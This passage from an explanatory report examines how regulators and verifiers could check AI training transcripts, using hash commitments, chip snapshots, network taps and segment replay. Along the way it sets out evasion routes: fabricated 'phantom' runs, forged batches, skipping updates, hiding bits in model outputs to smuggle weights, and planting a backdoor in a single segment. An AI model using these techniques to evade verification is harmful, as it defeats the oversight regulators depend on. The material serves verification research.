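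For these products, officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy its data, and seal its records. They can also order the company to retain all data and documents they consider necessary for judging compliance. This order is the closest thing in the Act to a requirement to preserve a transcript. It is uncertain how much the order covers, because it concerns the product and a company could argue that the underlying model's checkpoints fall outside it. The order also comes late, so it cannot preserve checkpoints that the developer overwrote during training.

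The gap could matter for years, because the AI Office has five years from the end of an infringement to fine the maker of such a product. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft regulation of October 2026 under which each of six investigative steps would restart this period, up to a limit of ten years. The draft would also protect secrets in the evidence file by letting a company under investigation see it only through outside advisers.

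The Act gives inspectors a clearer right to data for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. *Article 74* grants the authorities full access to the training, validation and testing datasets where they need it for their work. But the European Union has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Even then, the right will cover the datasets but not the order in which the developer used them. The Act gives inspectors no equally explicit right to the training data of the much larger model on which a recruitment tool may run.

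### California, New York and China

Since the start of 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must give the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points (a range is allowed), and the dates when the developer collected the data and first used them. It must also state whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information. The law has no general exception for trade secrets, which gives developers a strong reason to keep their descriptions vague. It also doesn't require developers to keep the underlying data for any set period.

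California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Their developers must publish a report with each new model, and the largest companies must also publish their framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers may redact trade secrets but must then keep the full text for five years. This text covers risks and precautions, so a verifier could not use it to replay the training.

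New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, came closer to requiring a repeatable record. It would have made developers keep records of their safety tests, detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, for as long as a model was in use and for five years afterward. The requirement covered tests of the model but not its training. The governor then negotiated changes that made the law more like California's and signed it in December 2025, to take effect in January 2027.

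China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, rely on inspection. A provider under inspection must explain the sources, size and types of its training data, the rules for labelling the data and how the algorithm works, and must give "technical and data support". Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. Under a February 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, developers also need collection records for data they gathered themselves. Such records can show where a text came from, but not whether or when the developer trained on it.

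### Lawyers in a locked room

In the United States, copyright plaintiffs have obtained closer access to training data than these disclosure laws provide. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI in San Francisco, among them Paul Tremblay and Sarah Silverman, agreed with the company on a protocol for inspecting its training data. OpenAI would provide the data in a secured room at its San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection. Visitors had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, show identification and enter their names in a log. They could not bring phones, cameras or their own computers into the room. They could take notes on a computer OpenAI supplied and copy them to another device under supervision at the end of the day, but the notes could not contain training data.

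The New York Times, in a separate lawsuit in New York, searched the data on two virtual machines (simulated computers) that OpenAI ran for the purpose. In a letter to the court on 20 November 2024, the newspaper's lawyers wrote that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours on the search that month. On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers had erased the programs and search results stored on one of the machines, though the lawyers wrote that they had no reason to think this was intentional. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the original folder structure and file names, so the lawyers could no longer use it to show where the newspaper's articles had gone into OpenAI's models. They had to redo about a week of work.

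OpenAI disputed this account. It told the court that the plaintiffs had asked for a change to the machine's configuration, and that the change had removed the folder structure and some file names from a drive meant only for temporary storage. It denied that any files were lost. Whoever was right, the inspectors' results were on a machine that the other side controlled, which a verifier would do well to avoid.

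Searching the files also can establish less than replaying the training. The newspaper's experts could find an article in the data and count the copies, but they would have needed the checkpoints and settings too to confirm by computation that these files, and no others, had produced a particular model. They could also search only the files OpenAI still had. In another copyright suit, OpenAI disclosed that in mid-2022 it had deleted two collections of books used to train GPT-3, because it was no longer using them. Authors first sued OpenAI about a year after the deletion.

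## How can a record be fixed before anyone sees it, and tied to what the chips did?

If OpenAI had published a hash of its book collections before training GPT-3, it could still have deleted them later, but it could not have presented different files as the originals. A developer can fix a whole transcript by publishing a hash of it, without showing any of the contents. Proving that the transcript describes what the chips computed is harder, because that takes evidence from outside the developer's control.

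### Eight batches under one hash

To check one batch against a single hash of the whole dataset, the verifier needs all the other batches too. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing in pairs. Suppose a run used eight batches. The developer hashes each one to get $h_1$ to $h_8$, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so that $h_{12} = H(h_1 \circ h_2)$, where $H$ is the hash function and $\circ$ means writing one thing after another. This gives four hashes. Repeating the process gives two, $h_{1234}$ and $h_{5678}$, and then one, called the root. The developer publishes the root.

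Later the verifier asks for batch 3. The developer hands over the batch and three hashes, $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{5678}$. The verifier hashes the batch to get $h_3$ and works up the tree:

$$h_{34} = H(h_3 \circ h_4), \qquad h_{1234} = H(h_{12} \circ h_{34}), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{1234} \circ h_{5678})$$

If the result equals the published root, this is the batch the developer committed to, and it was third in order. To substitute another batch, the developer would have to find a second input with the same hash at some step between the batch and the root, which nobody can feasibly do.

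Doubling the number of batches adds one hash to the proof. For the roughly 1.15 million batches of Llama 3.1 405B, a proof would contain 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. The same method works for weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the developer publish a single hash before training starts, computed from the root of the dataset, the root of the starting weights, and a hash of the full training specification. The developer can later open a single batch or one layer's weights and keep the rest secret. Their zero-knowledge proofs build on these commitments.

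### Steps in order, with a date

Checkpoints and intermediate results don't exist yet when training begins, so the developer has to commit to them along the way, in a hash chain. If $r_t$ is the root of everything recorded at step $t$, the chain's value at that step is

$$c_t = H(c_{t-1} \circ r_t)$$

Each value in the hash chain depends on all the earlier ones, so altering the record of step 500 changes every value from there on. But a developer who keeps the chain private can alter that record and recompute the rest, since a computer can calculate a million hashes in about a second. The chain is only useful if someone else holds some of its values and knows when they arrived.

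The developer can therefore send the latest value at regular intervals to the verifier or to a timestamping service, which signs it together with the time. A value signed on 1 March proves that all the material it covers existed by then. It doesn't prove the material was new, since the developer could have prepared it months earlier.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also use a signature to keep secret which steps the verifier will examine until the record is fixed. Before training, the verifier chooses a random seed that determines those steps and publishes a commitment to it. The developer publishes its chain during the run. The verifier signs the last value and only then reveals the seed. This prevents the developer from putting false steps where the verifier won't look, and the commitment prevents the verifier from changing its selection after seeing the chain. The signature doesn't preserve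 the files behind the hashes, so the developer still has to keep any that the verifier may ask for.

### Documents that anyone can guess

If a developer published a hash for every training document, anyone with a copy of a document could hash it and check whether the developer had used it, provided the copies were identical to the last character. A newspaper could do this with its own articles, and a competitor could do it with any public text. A Merkle root alone doesn't allow this, but the proof for batch 3 includes $h_4$, which the verifier can use to test guesses about batch 4.

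If messages are short, an attacker can work out their text from the hashes alone. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, analyse this attack on a device that hashes the traffic leaving a data centre. If each message contains one token of a chatbot's answer and is otherwise predictable, the attacker can read the whole answer using a table of 200,000 hashes, one for each token in the vocabulary. A chip as fast as those for Bitcoin mining could compute $5.2 \times 10^{20}$ hashes in a month, enough to cover every possible sequence of three tokens, or of six if only about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many messages together.

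For training documents, the usual remedy is a salt, a long random number that the developer adds to the document before hashing it. The published value is $H(\text{salt} \circ \text{document})$. With a 256-bit salt, an attacker who has the right document would still have to try up to $2^{256}$ salts to confirm it. The developer keeps the salts secret and reveals each one only when opening its document to the verifier. Each document needs its own salt, because revealing a shared one would expose the other documents to guessing again.

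### A seed made from the data

A developer can also commit, on time and with salt, to a dataset designed to deceive. It might choose starting weights close to the finished model, or compose batches whose gradients push the weights where it wants them. Choi and colleagues make both much harder by requiring the developer to compute the run's random seed from the dataset:

$$s = H(h_1 \circ h_2 \circ \dots \circ h_a \circ s_{rand})$$

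Here $h_1$ to $h_a$ are the hashes of the individual data points in some initial order, and $s_{rand}$ is a 32-bit number the developer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. One public generator turns the seed $s$ into the starting weights, and another turns it into the training order. The developer holds out the last data points in that order as test data, so it can't handpick those either. A verifier who has the data, or just their hashes, can recompute the seed and check that the developer used it.

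Changing one bit of a document changes its hash, which changes the seed and so the order of all the training data. Suppose a developer trains on a forbidden document and later replaces it in the record with a recipe. The altered dataset gives a new seed, so the starting weights and the positions of nearly all the documents no longer match the recorded checkpoints. A verifier can detect the wrong order statistically, because a model's loss is temporarily lower on data from the most recent segment of training. A verifier can use this test to find only which segment a document belonged to, so the developer has to save at least two checkpoints per pass through the data.

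The rule also blocks forged batches. To design a batch that moves the weights in a chosen direction, a forger has to know the weights at that step. Those depend on the starting weights and all earlier batches, which depend on the seed, and the seed depends on the complete dataset. Adding the forged batch therefore changes the seed, and training never reaches the weights the batch was designed for.

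A developer could still try many seeds and keep a convenient one. This would be easy with eight batches, because there are only 40,320 possible orders and $s_{rand}$ alone allows 4.3 billion attempts. With 60 batches there are about $10^{82}$ orders, so trying seeds is hopeless. For the same reason, a developer could salt the hashes in the formula without weakening the rule much. The salts would give it more seeds to try, but it can already get a new seed by adding a space to a document.

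This reasoning treats the hash function as a "random oracle", an ideal source that returns a fresh random number for every new input. No real function is a random oracle, and Choi and colleagues leave open which real cryptographic tool could replace it. They also assume that honest training from a random start will not happen to produce a model the developer wants to disguise. This is false for simple linear models, where every start leads to nearly the same weights, so a developer could slightly change the dataset, train by the rules, and get almost the same model.

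Training a network with several layers can end at many equivalent sets of weights. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's outputs, so a layer of $b$ units has $b!$ equivalent arrangements. A random start is equally likely to lead to each of them. If these arrangements lie far apart, the developer would need an impossible number of attempts to end near a particular one. Choi and colleagues make this argument informally and don't prove it. The rule would also fail against data that produced a chosen gradient regardless of the weights, but they know of no way to make such data.

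In practice, the developer must have the complete dataset before the first step. Meta changed its data during Llama 3's training, so it would have had to compute a new seed for each new portion. Choi and colleagues allow this if each portion is large enough that nobody can try all its possible orders. The method does not work if the model generates its own training data during training. The seed also can't reveal undeclared data that the developer mixed in, so the verifier has to find it by replaying segments.

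### A consistent record of a run that never happened

All the commitments so far come from the developer. Suppose it trained a harmless model last year, following every rule, and kept the complete record secret. This year it publishes the commitments day by day, as if its chips were training that model now, while they actually train a forbidden one. The hashes open correctly, the dates are in order, and every step the verifier replays gives the recorded result, even though the chips did not perform the recorded run in those months.

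Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call such invented work "phantom computations" and conclude that the verifier needs independent evidence. This could come from the chips' memory or the traffic between them.

### Snapshots from the chips' memory

Shavit proposes using a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, to record what the chip did. At random moments, the firmware would briefly halt the chip, copy the part of the weights in its memory to the developer's storage, and compute a hash of that copy. It would store the hash where only the firmware can write, or sign it and send it to the verifier's server. The timing has to be random because a developer who could predict it could load harmless weights just before each snapshot. If the developer republished last year's record while training a forbidden model, the snapshots would contain that model's weights, for which the developer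 has no acceptable transcript.

The firmware could also log the developer's commitment to its data and settings at the start of a run. This would prove that the developer made the commitment before the snapshots, when it could not yet know which weights the snapshots would contain.

A developer has physical access to its chips and could, with enough effort, disable the logging. Shavit expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector can find. Inspectors would therefore pick chips at random and visit them, or have them brought to a neutral site. They would compare each serial number with a register, read out the hashes and look for signs of tampering. One chip from a forbidden run is enough to expose it, so they need to see only a sample. In each inspection period of $T_m$ days, the number of chips they must inspect is

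$$n \geq \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log\left(1-\frac{Q}{aTC}\left(1-e^{-fT_m}\right)\right)} \cdot \frac{T_m}{T}$$

where $p$ is the desired probability of catching the run, $Q$ the number of operations in it, $a$ the operations one chip can do per day, $T$ the length of the run in days, $C$ the number of chips the developer owns, and $f$ the number of snapshots per chip per day. The fraction $Q/(aTC)$ is the share of the chips that the run needs. The expression in the inner brackets is the probability that a chip has logged at least one snapshot during the period.

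Take a developer with 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips who spreads a run of Chinchilla's size over a year. The run needs about 18 of the chips, or 1.8%. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average and inspectors come every 30 days, a chip in the run has a 95% chance of having logged something. A randomly chosen chip then exposes the run with a probability of 1.7%. To catch the run with 90% probability, inspectors have to check 132 chips a year, or about 11 per visit. Shavit's figures for other cases, again in inspections per year, include these:

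| Training run | Operations | Developer owns 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ | 132 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| Projected model, 280 billion weights | $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected model, 1 trillion weights | $1.27 \times 10^{26}$ | too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |

By the same formula, catching a run of Llama 3.1 405B's size among 100,000 chips would take about 200 inspections a year. The method works best for the largest runs, which occupy the most chips. Faster chips increase the number of inspections needed, because a run of the same size uses fewer of them. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that catching a run of $10^{25}$ operations anywhere in the world would take 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year,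 this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

These figures apply only to runs at least twice as large as the rules allow. A snapshot from the first half of such a run doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped at the limit.

Inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about. When Shavit wrote in 2023, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Chips in the register also do other work, such as climate modelling, and the firmware can't easily distinguish this from training. Until there is a simple way to do so, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging, so a developer could train on those. The weights are also awkward to locate, because training programs store them in different parts of the memory. Shavit suggests logging the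 program too, so that the verifier can work out afterward where the weights were.

For this to work, chipmakers would have to write the logging firmware and prevent their chips from running anything else, including older versions without the logging. Nvidia used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. Governments would have to set up the register of chip owners and update it when chips change owners. A verifier from another country would need some assurance that the chipmaker had not left a back door for the developer. Shavit presents this as a high-level design, and the inspection numbers come from calculations, not trials.

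### Recording the traffic between machines

Large models don't fit on one chip, so the chips in a training run constantly exchange results and gradients. A network tap is a device that copies this traffic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would put taps on the links between servers and have them hash the messages into a separate Merkle tree. The developer's commitments would then have to agree with hashes that the developer did not make.

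They illustrate this with a network of two layers, each on its own server. At every step, the first server sends its results forward and the second sends a gradient back. The developer commits to the results, and the tap hashes the message that carried them. Later, the verifier picks a number at random from the results. The developer has to prove that this number is in the developer's Merkle tree and at the right place in the message the tap hashed. A developer that republished last year's record to hide a forbidden run would fail this check, because the tap would have hashed the forbidden run's messages.

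The verifier can also count the messages between servers. If a run needs an exchange at every step, the number of exchanges shows how many steps the run took. The verifier can compare that with the declared number without seeing the data behind any hash.

The verifier could install its own taps or rely on network cards that sign the hashes they compute. Cards are easier to introduce, but the verifier has to trust their firmware and their supplier. Nvidia's BlueField-3 card can also hash only about 10 GB per second, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider marginal for a large cluster.

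Taps between servers miss all data that stays inside a server. A server typically holds eight chips that communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection, and developers often divide each layer's calculations among these chips. A model small enough for one server could train without sending anything past a tap. Baker and colleagues consider it very difficult to tap individual chips' connections, which carry terabytes per second. Connections between servers carry closer to 100 GB per second and use more modular equipment.

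The difficulty of tapping a connection also depends on the type of cable. Cankaya's research note of April 2026, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, explains that a simple splitter can divert some of the light from an optical fibre without disturbing the connection. With copper cables, which are common within racks, a device has to read the signal and send it on, or the manufacturer has to build the tap into the network switch. Cankaya expects either to take at least a year before production could begin. Cankaya estimates that taps for the optical links within a data centre would cost 0.2 to 1.5% as much as the whole facility, and would probably have them record random samples because the volume of traffic is so large.

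Cankaya also considers taps on the network that connects the chips to storage. These would record which datasets the chips read and which checkpoints they save, and a verifier could compare both directly with the transcript. Any tap must separate the content of a message from the technical headers around it, because developers rarely keep the headers and could not reproduce a hash of the raw signal without them.

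The hardest unsolved problem is matching the messages to the developer's record. The software that moves data between chips splits the data differently depending on its settings, and many messages contain partial sums that don't appear in the record. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest modifying this software to use a fixed, documented format, or persuading the manufacturer to offer one. The developer must also be able to repeat a step bit for bit. Their list of things still to be built includes an open tap design that can hash 400 gigabits per second and that both sides can examine.

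Engineers have made more progress on limiting the traffic between machines, which is simpler than recording it. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which such limits separated training from inference, the running of finished models. It also mentions a prototype by the engineering firm Amodo that enforces the limits with programmable network processors. A limit leaves no record to compare with a transcript, but it could stop a developer from training on chips it had declared for inference.

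### Recording what enters and leaves the building

Tapping only the data centre's connections to the outside world is much cheaper, at less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre by Cankaya's estimate. In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues proposed a "Secure Gateway Device" that hashes all traffic in both directions and sends the hashes to the verifier, while the developer keeps the data. The verifier can later choose any hash, and the developer has to supply the matching data to a secure facility for checking. A developer could still train a forbidden model inside the data centre, but if it sent the finished weights out over the network, it would later have to account for them.

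A sender could get around this by hiding data in parts of a message that nobody checks. Internet connections contain numbers the sender can choose freely, such as the port number, and choosing between 5000 and 5001 transmits one bit. The timing of messages can also carry information. The device therefore replaces the freely chosen numbers with random ones and sends messages on a fixed schedule. If one side alone supplied the random numbers, it could use them to send its own signals, so each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them.

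Rival states would struggle to agree on a processor that both trust to do this correctly, so the design uses optical splitters. The developer receives a copy of everything sent to the verifier and can confirm that it contains only correct hashes. The verifier has its own splitter, which lets it check whether the developer's equipment altered the hashes on the way.

The largest remaining gap is in the answers that language models send to users. Rounding differences can change an answer, so a check by replay must tolerate small deviations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a developer could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the developer could send 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days. This is the worst case, in which every chip is fully occupied and the developer controls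 all the answers. Exactly repeatable calculations would close most of the gap. By comparison, a developer who faked hardware failures and used their timing as a code could send only about 1,000 bits a day.

For a training transcript, the gateway gives less direct evidence than taps between servers, because gradients never leave the building. It can help establish when a dataset arrived and when a model left, if they travelled over the network. The design also assumes that data has no other way out, so guards or cameras would have to make sure nobody carries out a disk or installs a radio transmitter. It does not restrict hidden messages sent into the data centre.

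Cankaya and colleagues tested the idea in a Python simulation that handled 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans message headers at that speed, and the German stock exchange uses programmable taps to timestamp trades. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

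The gateway would still miss a forbidden model that stays in the data centre and sends out only a few bits. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore combines taps with memory wipes, which clear the machines of anything the developer has not declared. Baker and colleagues suggest that taps able to send data into a cluster could help by checking that most of its memory contains either declared weights or random data supplied for the test. A hidden model would then have to fit into the remaining memory.

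## How can a verifier check a transcript without repeating the whole run?

A verifier that repeated every training run in full would need as much computing power as all the developers it supervises put together. Choi and colleagues therefore combine two methods that need less computing power. The verifier replays a small share of the segments, and it runs quick statistical tests on all of them to find the ones most worth replaying. Both methods require the developer to show the verifier its data, weights and code.

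### Replaying one segment

Suppose the verifier picks segment 412. The developer hands over checkpoints 411 and 412, the batches used between them and the settings, and the verifier checks these against the hashes the developer published earlier. It then loads checkpoint 411, including the optimiser state, runs the recorded batches through the training program in order, and compares the resulting weights with checkpoint 412. Rounding differs between machines, so the two rarely agree exactly. The verifier therefore measures how far apart they are in proportion to how far the weights moved:

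$$e_i = \frac{\|\hat{W}_i - W_i\|}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat{W}_i - W_{i-1}\| + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|\right)}$$

$W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the recorded checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, $\hat{W}_i$ is the result of the replay, and the double bars mean straight-line distance. If the recorded weights moved 10 units, the replayed weights moved 10.2, and the two end points are 0.5 apart, then $e_i$ is 0.5 divided by 10.1, or about 0.05. The segment passes if $e_i$ is below a tolerance $\epsilon$. A segment gets the highest possible value, 2, if the developer skipped the training and recorded the same weights at both ends.

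Dividing by the movement helps expose false records whose weights barely move between checkpoints. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes such records. They pass when the verifier allows the same absolute error everywhere, because the whole movement fits within the allowance. With the formula above, the score is close to 2 if the recorded weights move and the replayed weights stay still, however small the movement.

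### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance must be loose enough for honest developers to pass and tight enough to catch false segments. In Nguyen and colleagues' method, the verifier trains its own model, replays segments of that run, and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error it finds. Their error measure differs slightly from the one above, and a segment nobody trained scores 1 instead of 2.

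For one of the three networks, an image classifier, the chips did not repeat calculations exactly, and the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. About 3% of honest runs of this network failed the replay check. One false run passed because the verifier happened to draw the segment in which real training had stopped. The first 35 of that segment's 50 steps were real, so its error was 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65.

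A single distance can also hide a small but well-aimed change. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *OVIG* that common operations such as clipping, which limits the size of an update, can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. And an average over millions of weights barely reflects a change in a few of them. The researchers therefore compute the gradient on the same batch at both the recorded and replayed end points, and compare the two gradients number by number. They then check the full range of differences against those from honest replays on ten types of chip.

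In tests by Su and colleagues on language and image models, this check caught every attack they tried, including one by an opponent who knew the rule and tried to stay within it. The same opponent got past the distance test of Jia and colleagues in at least one setting, and past the memorisation test described below. Su and colleagues do not cover attacks on the optimiser state, so a verifier would have to compare the optimiser state separately.

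### The segments have to join up

A developer could train one model honestly, offer segments of that run for replay, and submit a different model. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol, as described, does not prevent this. The verifier can prevent it by checking that the first segment starts from the declared starting weights, that each later segment starts from the weights the previous one ended with, and that the last ends with the submitted model. These checks take little computation because they need only the hashes, so the verifier can run them on every segment.

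However, replaying a segment checks only that segment. If the developer secretly used forbidden data in segment 412, segment 413 will still pass, because the chips did train from the altered weights as recorded. To catch this with replay, the verifier has to select segment 412 itself.

### How many segments to replay

If a share $s$ of the segments is false and the verifier replays $k$ segments chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is

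$$P = 1 - (1-s)^k$$

If 1% of the segments are false, a verifier who replays 300 segments at random has a $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one false segment. If 10% are false, 29 replays give about the same chance. Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on small networks with at most about 500,000 weights, replaying ten segments of each run. When half of a run was invented, no false runs passed, compared with the 0.1% the formula predicts. When 30% was invented, 2 to 4% passed, depending on the network, compared with a predicted 3%. When 10% was invented, 31 to 49% passed, compared with a predicted 35%.

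The formula assumes that the verifier might draw the same segment twice. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, a system for checking training that a customer has outsourced, give the exact version for drawing each segment at most once:

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-m}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

$N$ is the number of segments and $m$ the number of false ones. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain no false segment. If 10 of 975 segments are false, replaying 300 segments gives a 97.5% chance of catching at least one false segment, and replaying about 250 gives a 95% chance.

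The number of replays depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the size of the run. The cost of each replay depends on how long the segments are. Llama 3.1 405B's 15.6 trillion tokens make 975 segments of 16 billion tokens each. Replaying 300 of them would take 31% of the computation of the original run, or about 20 days on Meta's 16,384 chips. Shorter segments make the same 300 replays much cheaper, but the developer has to store more checkpoints:

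| Segments | Tokens per segment | Cost of 300 replays | Storage for full checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 975 | 16 billion | 31% of the run | 5.6 PB |
| 9,750 | 1.6 billion | 3.1% | 56 PB |
| 97,500 | 160 million | 0.31% | 560 PB |

The last row would need more than twice the capacity of Meta's storage system. The middle row looks feasible but expensive. At the prices that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, going from 975 to 9,750 checkpoints would add about \$31 million a year in storage and save about \$28 million in replays of a run that cost \$100 million. Slower archive storage would favor more checkpoints. The developer pays for the storage and the verifier usually pays for the replays, so a rule that lets the developer choose the spacing between checkpoints will probably lead to long segments.

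Longer segments also let rounding differences accumulate during the replay, which may force the verifier to accept larger errors. But when Su and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3, an open language model, their gradient test still caught all the attacks with a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step. This change cut storage by a factor of 1,996.

### Short segments without the storage

Nguyen and colleagues reduce storage by drawing the sample during the run. After each pass through the data, the developer publishes a hash of the checkpoints from that pass. A random number that nobody could have known earlier then determines which segments the verifier will check, and the developer deletes the others. In their experiments, this took 5 to 17 times less space than keeping everything. But if the total number of checks is fixed, the developer knows after the last draw that nobody will check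 the rest of the run. Drawing each segment independently with a fixed probability would avoid this, but the total number of checks would then vary by chance.

Choi and colleagues suggest that the verifier pick a long segment of the run and have the developer train it again, this time saving many checkpoints. The verifier then replays a few of the short stretches between them. The developer, who already has the right hardware, therefore does most of the computation. A dishonest developer could try to confine the whole mismatch to one short stretch, but the weights would then have to change abruptly there, which the verifier could see from the checkpoints.

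Liu and Sharma shorten the segment to a single update. A sealed program on the developer's machines replays a random 1% of updates during training, while the weights from before and after each update are still in memory, so the developer doesn't have to store them. If 300 updates are false, the chance of catching at least one is again about 95%, but 300 updates are less than 0.03% of a run as long as Llama's. In tests with models spread over several chips, the system slowed training by at most 19%. The verifier must trust the sealed program, though, and have it in place before the run begins.

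### When only one segment is false

Sampling works badly against a developer who needs to falsify very few segments. The chance of finding a single false segment equals the share of segments that the verifier replays, so replaying 30 of 975 segments would find it about 3% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a developer who tampers with one segment to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret input triggers. Their ten replays would have caught this in only 1.5 to 12% of cases, depending on the length of the run.

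A 3% risk of detection may still deter a developer from cheating if the penalty is high enough. Su and colleagues have the developer pay a deposit that it loses if a replay fails, and work out how large the deposit must be. Ignoring any savings on training and the risk of false alarms, a developer that cheats at a 3% risk of detection loses on average only if the penalty is more than about 31 times the gain. Such a deposit would be hard to arrange for a company that stands to gain billions.

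False alarms also limit how many segments a verifier can usefully replay. If an honest segment fails once in 1,000 replays, an honest developer has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 replays. Choi and colleagues recommend replaying a failed segment several more times before drawing conclusions, to see whether the recorded weights lie outside the normal scatter.

### Choosing segments by their looks

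A verifier can concentrate on segments that look odd instead of drawing all segments with equal probability. Jia and colleagues proposed replaying the largest updates. Xia and colleagues later scored each step by how unusual its changes in loss and weights were. They drew part of the sample from the highest-scoring steps and the rest from all remaining steps.

Using scores to choose which steps to check helps with some kinds of cheating but not others. In 200-step test runs of a model with 7 billion weights, 9 of 15 steps with a wrong learning rate ended up in the high-scoring group, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates did. Xia and colleagues then measured how long an audit would take if it had to have a 90% chance of including a false step. Compared with purely random sampling, using the scores shortened the audit by 49% and 67% in two cases with wrong learning rates, but lengthened it by 38%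 in a case with skipped updates. The researchers knew where the false steps were when they set the sample sizes, which a real verifier would not. The scores also depend on losses and weight changes that the developer reports and can smooth, so part of the sample has to remain random.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar limit. They tested whether three statistical detectors could tell invented runs from honest ones using the gradient statistics the developer reported for each step. None did much better than chance, because the cheating developer had copied the statistics from genuine training. A verifier therefore needs a signal that it can measure itself.

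### What a model remembers of its last lesson

Choi and colleagues found such a signal in the checkpoints. A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training goes on. The verifier can measure it by running the model on a document without any training. For a document $d$ and weights $W$, memorisation is

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \underset{d' \in D_v}{\text{mean}}\; \mathcal{L}(d', W) - \mathcal{L}(d, W)$$

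$\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $D_v$ is a set of documents that the developer held out of training. If the average loss on $D_v$ is 3.20 and the loss on $d$ is 3.05, the memorisation of $d$ is 0.15.

Some documents are simply easier to predict than others, so the change from one checkpoint to the next is more informative:

$$\Delta_{\mathcal{M}}(d, i) = \mathcal{M}(d, W_i) - \mathcal{M}(d, W_{i-1})$$

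If memorisation of the same document was 0.03 at the previous checkpoint, the change is 0.12. For documents from segment $i$, the change should be unusually large at checkpoint $i$. If the developer made up the checkpoint, or trained on the data in a different order, the change won't be unusually large.

A single document is weak evidence, so the verifier tests a sample. It takes, say, 100 documents from segment 412 and counts how many have a larger $\Delta_{\mathcal{M}}$ at checkpoint 412 than the median document in the training set. If the recorded order were false, each document would have a 50% chance of exceeding the median, and a count of 65 or more would occur only about once in 570 tries. The verifier can combine the counts from all checkpoints, so it needs few documents from each.

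### How much did the developer skip?

The same measurements give an upper limit on how much of the declared data the developer didn't use. The verifier chooses a low percentage $p$, such as 10%, and finds the value of $\Delta_{\mathcal{M}}$ below which that percentage of the held-out documents fall. Let $F_p$ be the share of documents in a given set that fall below this value. $F_p$ equals $p$ for the held-out documents by construction, and it should be much lower for documents the model has just trained on.

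Documents that the developer skipped behave like held-out ones, because the model never saw them. If the developer skipped a share $\kappa$ of segment $i$, whose data are $\Pi_i$, these documents alone contribute $\kappa \cdot F_p(D_v)$ to the segment's total. It follows that

$$\lambda_i = \frac{F_p(\Pi_i)}{F_p(D_v)} \geq \kappa$$

Suppose 0.5% of the sampled documents from a segment lie below the 10% mark. Then $\lambda_i$ is 0.05, and the developer can have skipped at most about 5% of the segment. If 4% lie below it, the limit is 40%. That is a good reason to replay the segment, but it doesn't show that the developer skipped 40%, since the model may have memorized little of the segment.

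The calculation takes far less computation than training. For each segment, Choi and colleagues use samples the size of 1% of its data. They run a sample of the segment's own documents through two checkpoints, and they run a sample of held-out documents and a sample from the whole training set through one checkpoint each. Running a model on data takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so these four passes add up to 4/3 of 1%, or about 1.3% of the original run, not counting the replays. For Llama 3.1 405B, 1.3% would be about $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations, almost as much as it took to train Chinchilla. A verifier could probably use smaller samples, because the effect was often still visible at 0.1%, and it was clearer in larger models.

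### The 2023 experiments

Choi and colleagues tried their tests on GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved 18 checkpoints. They also used three of EleutherAI's Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. On honest transcripts, average memorisation of a segment was highest at the checkpoint right after it. This also held when they trained GPT-2 on the same data twice, in a new order the second time.

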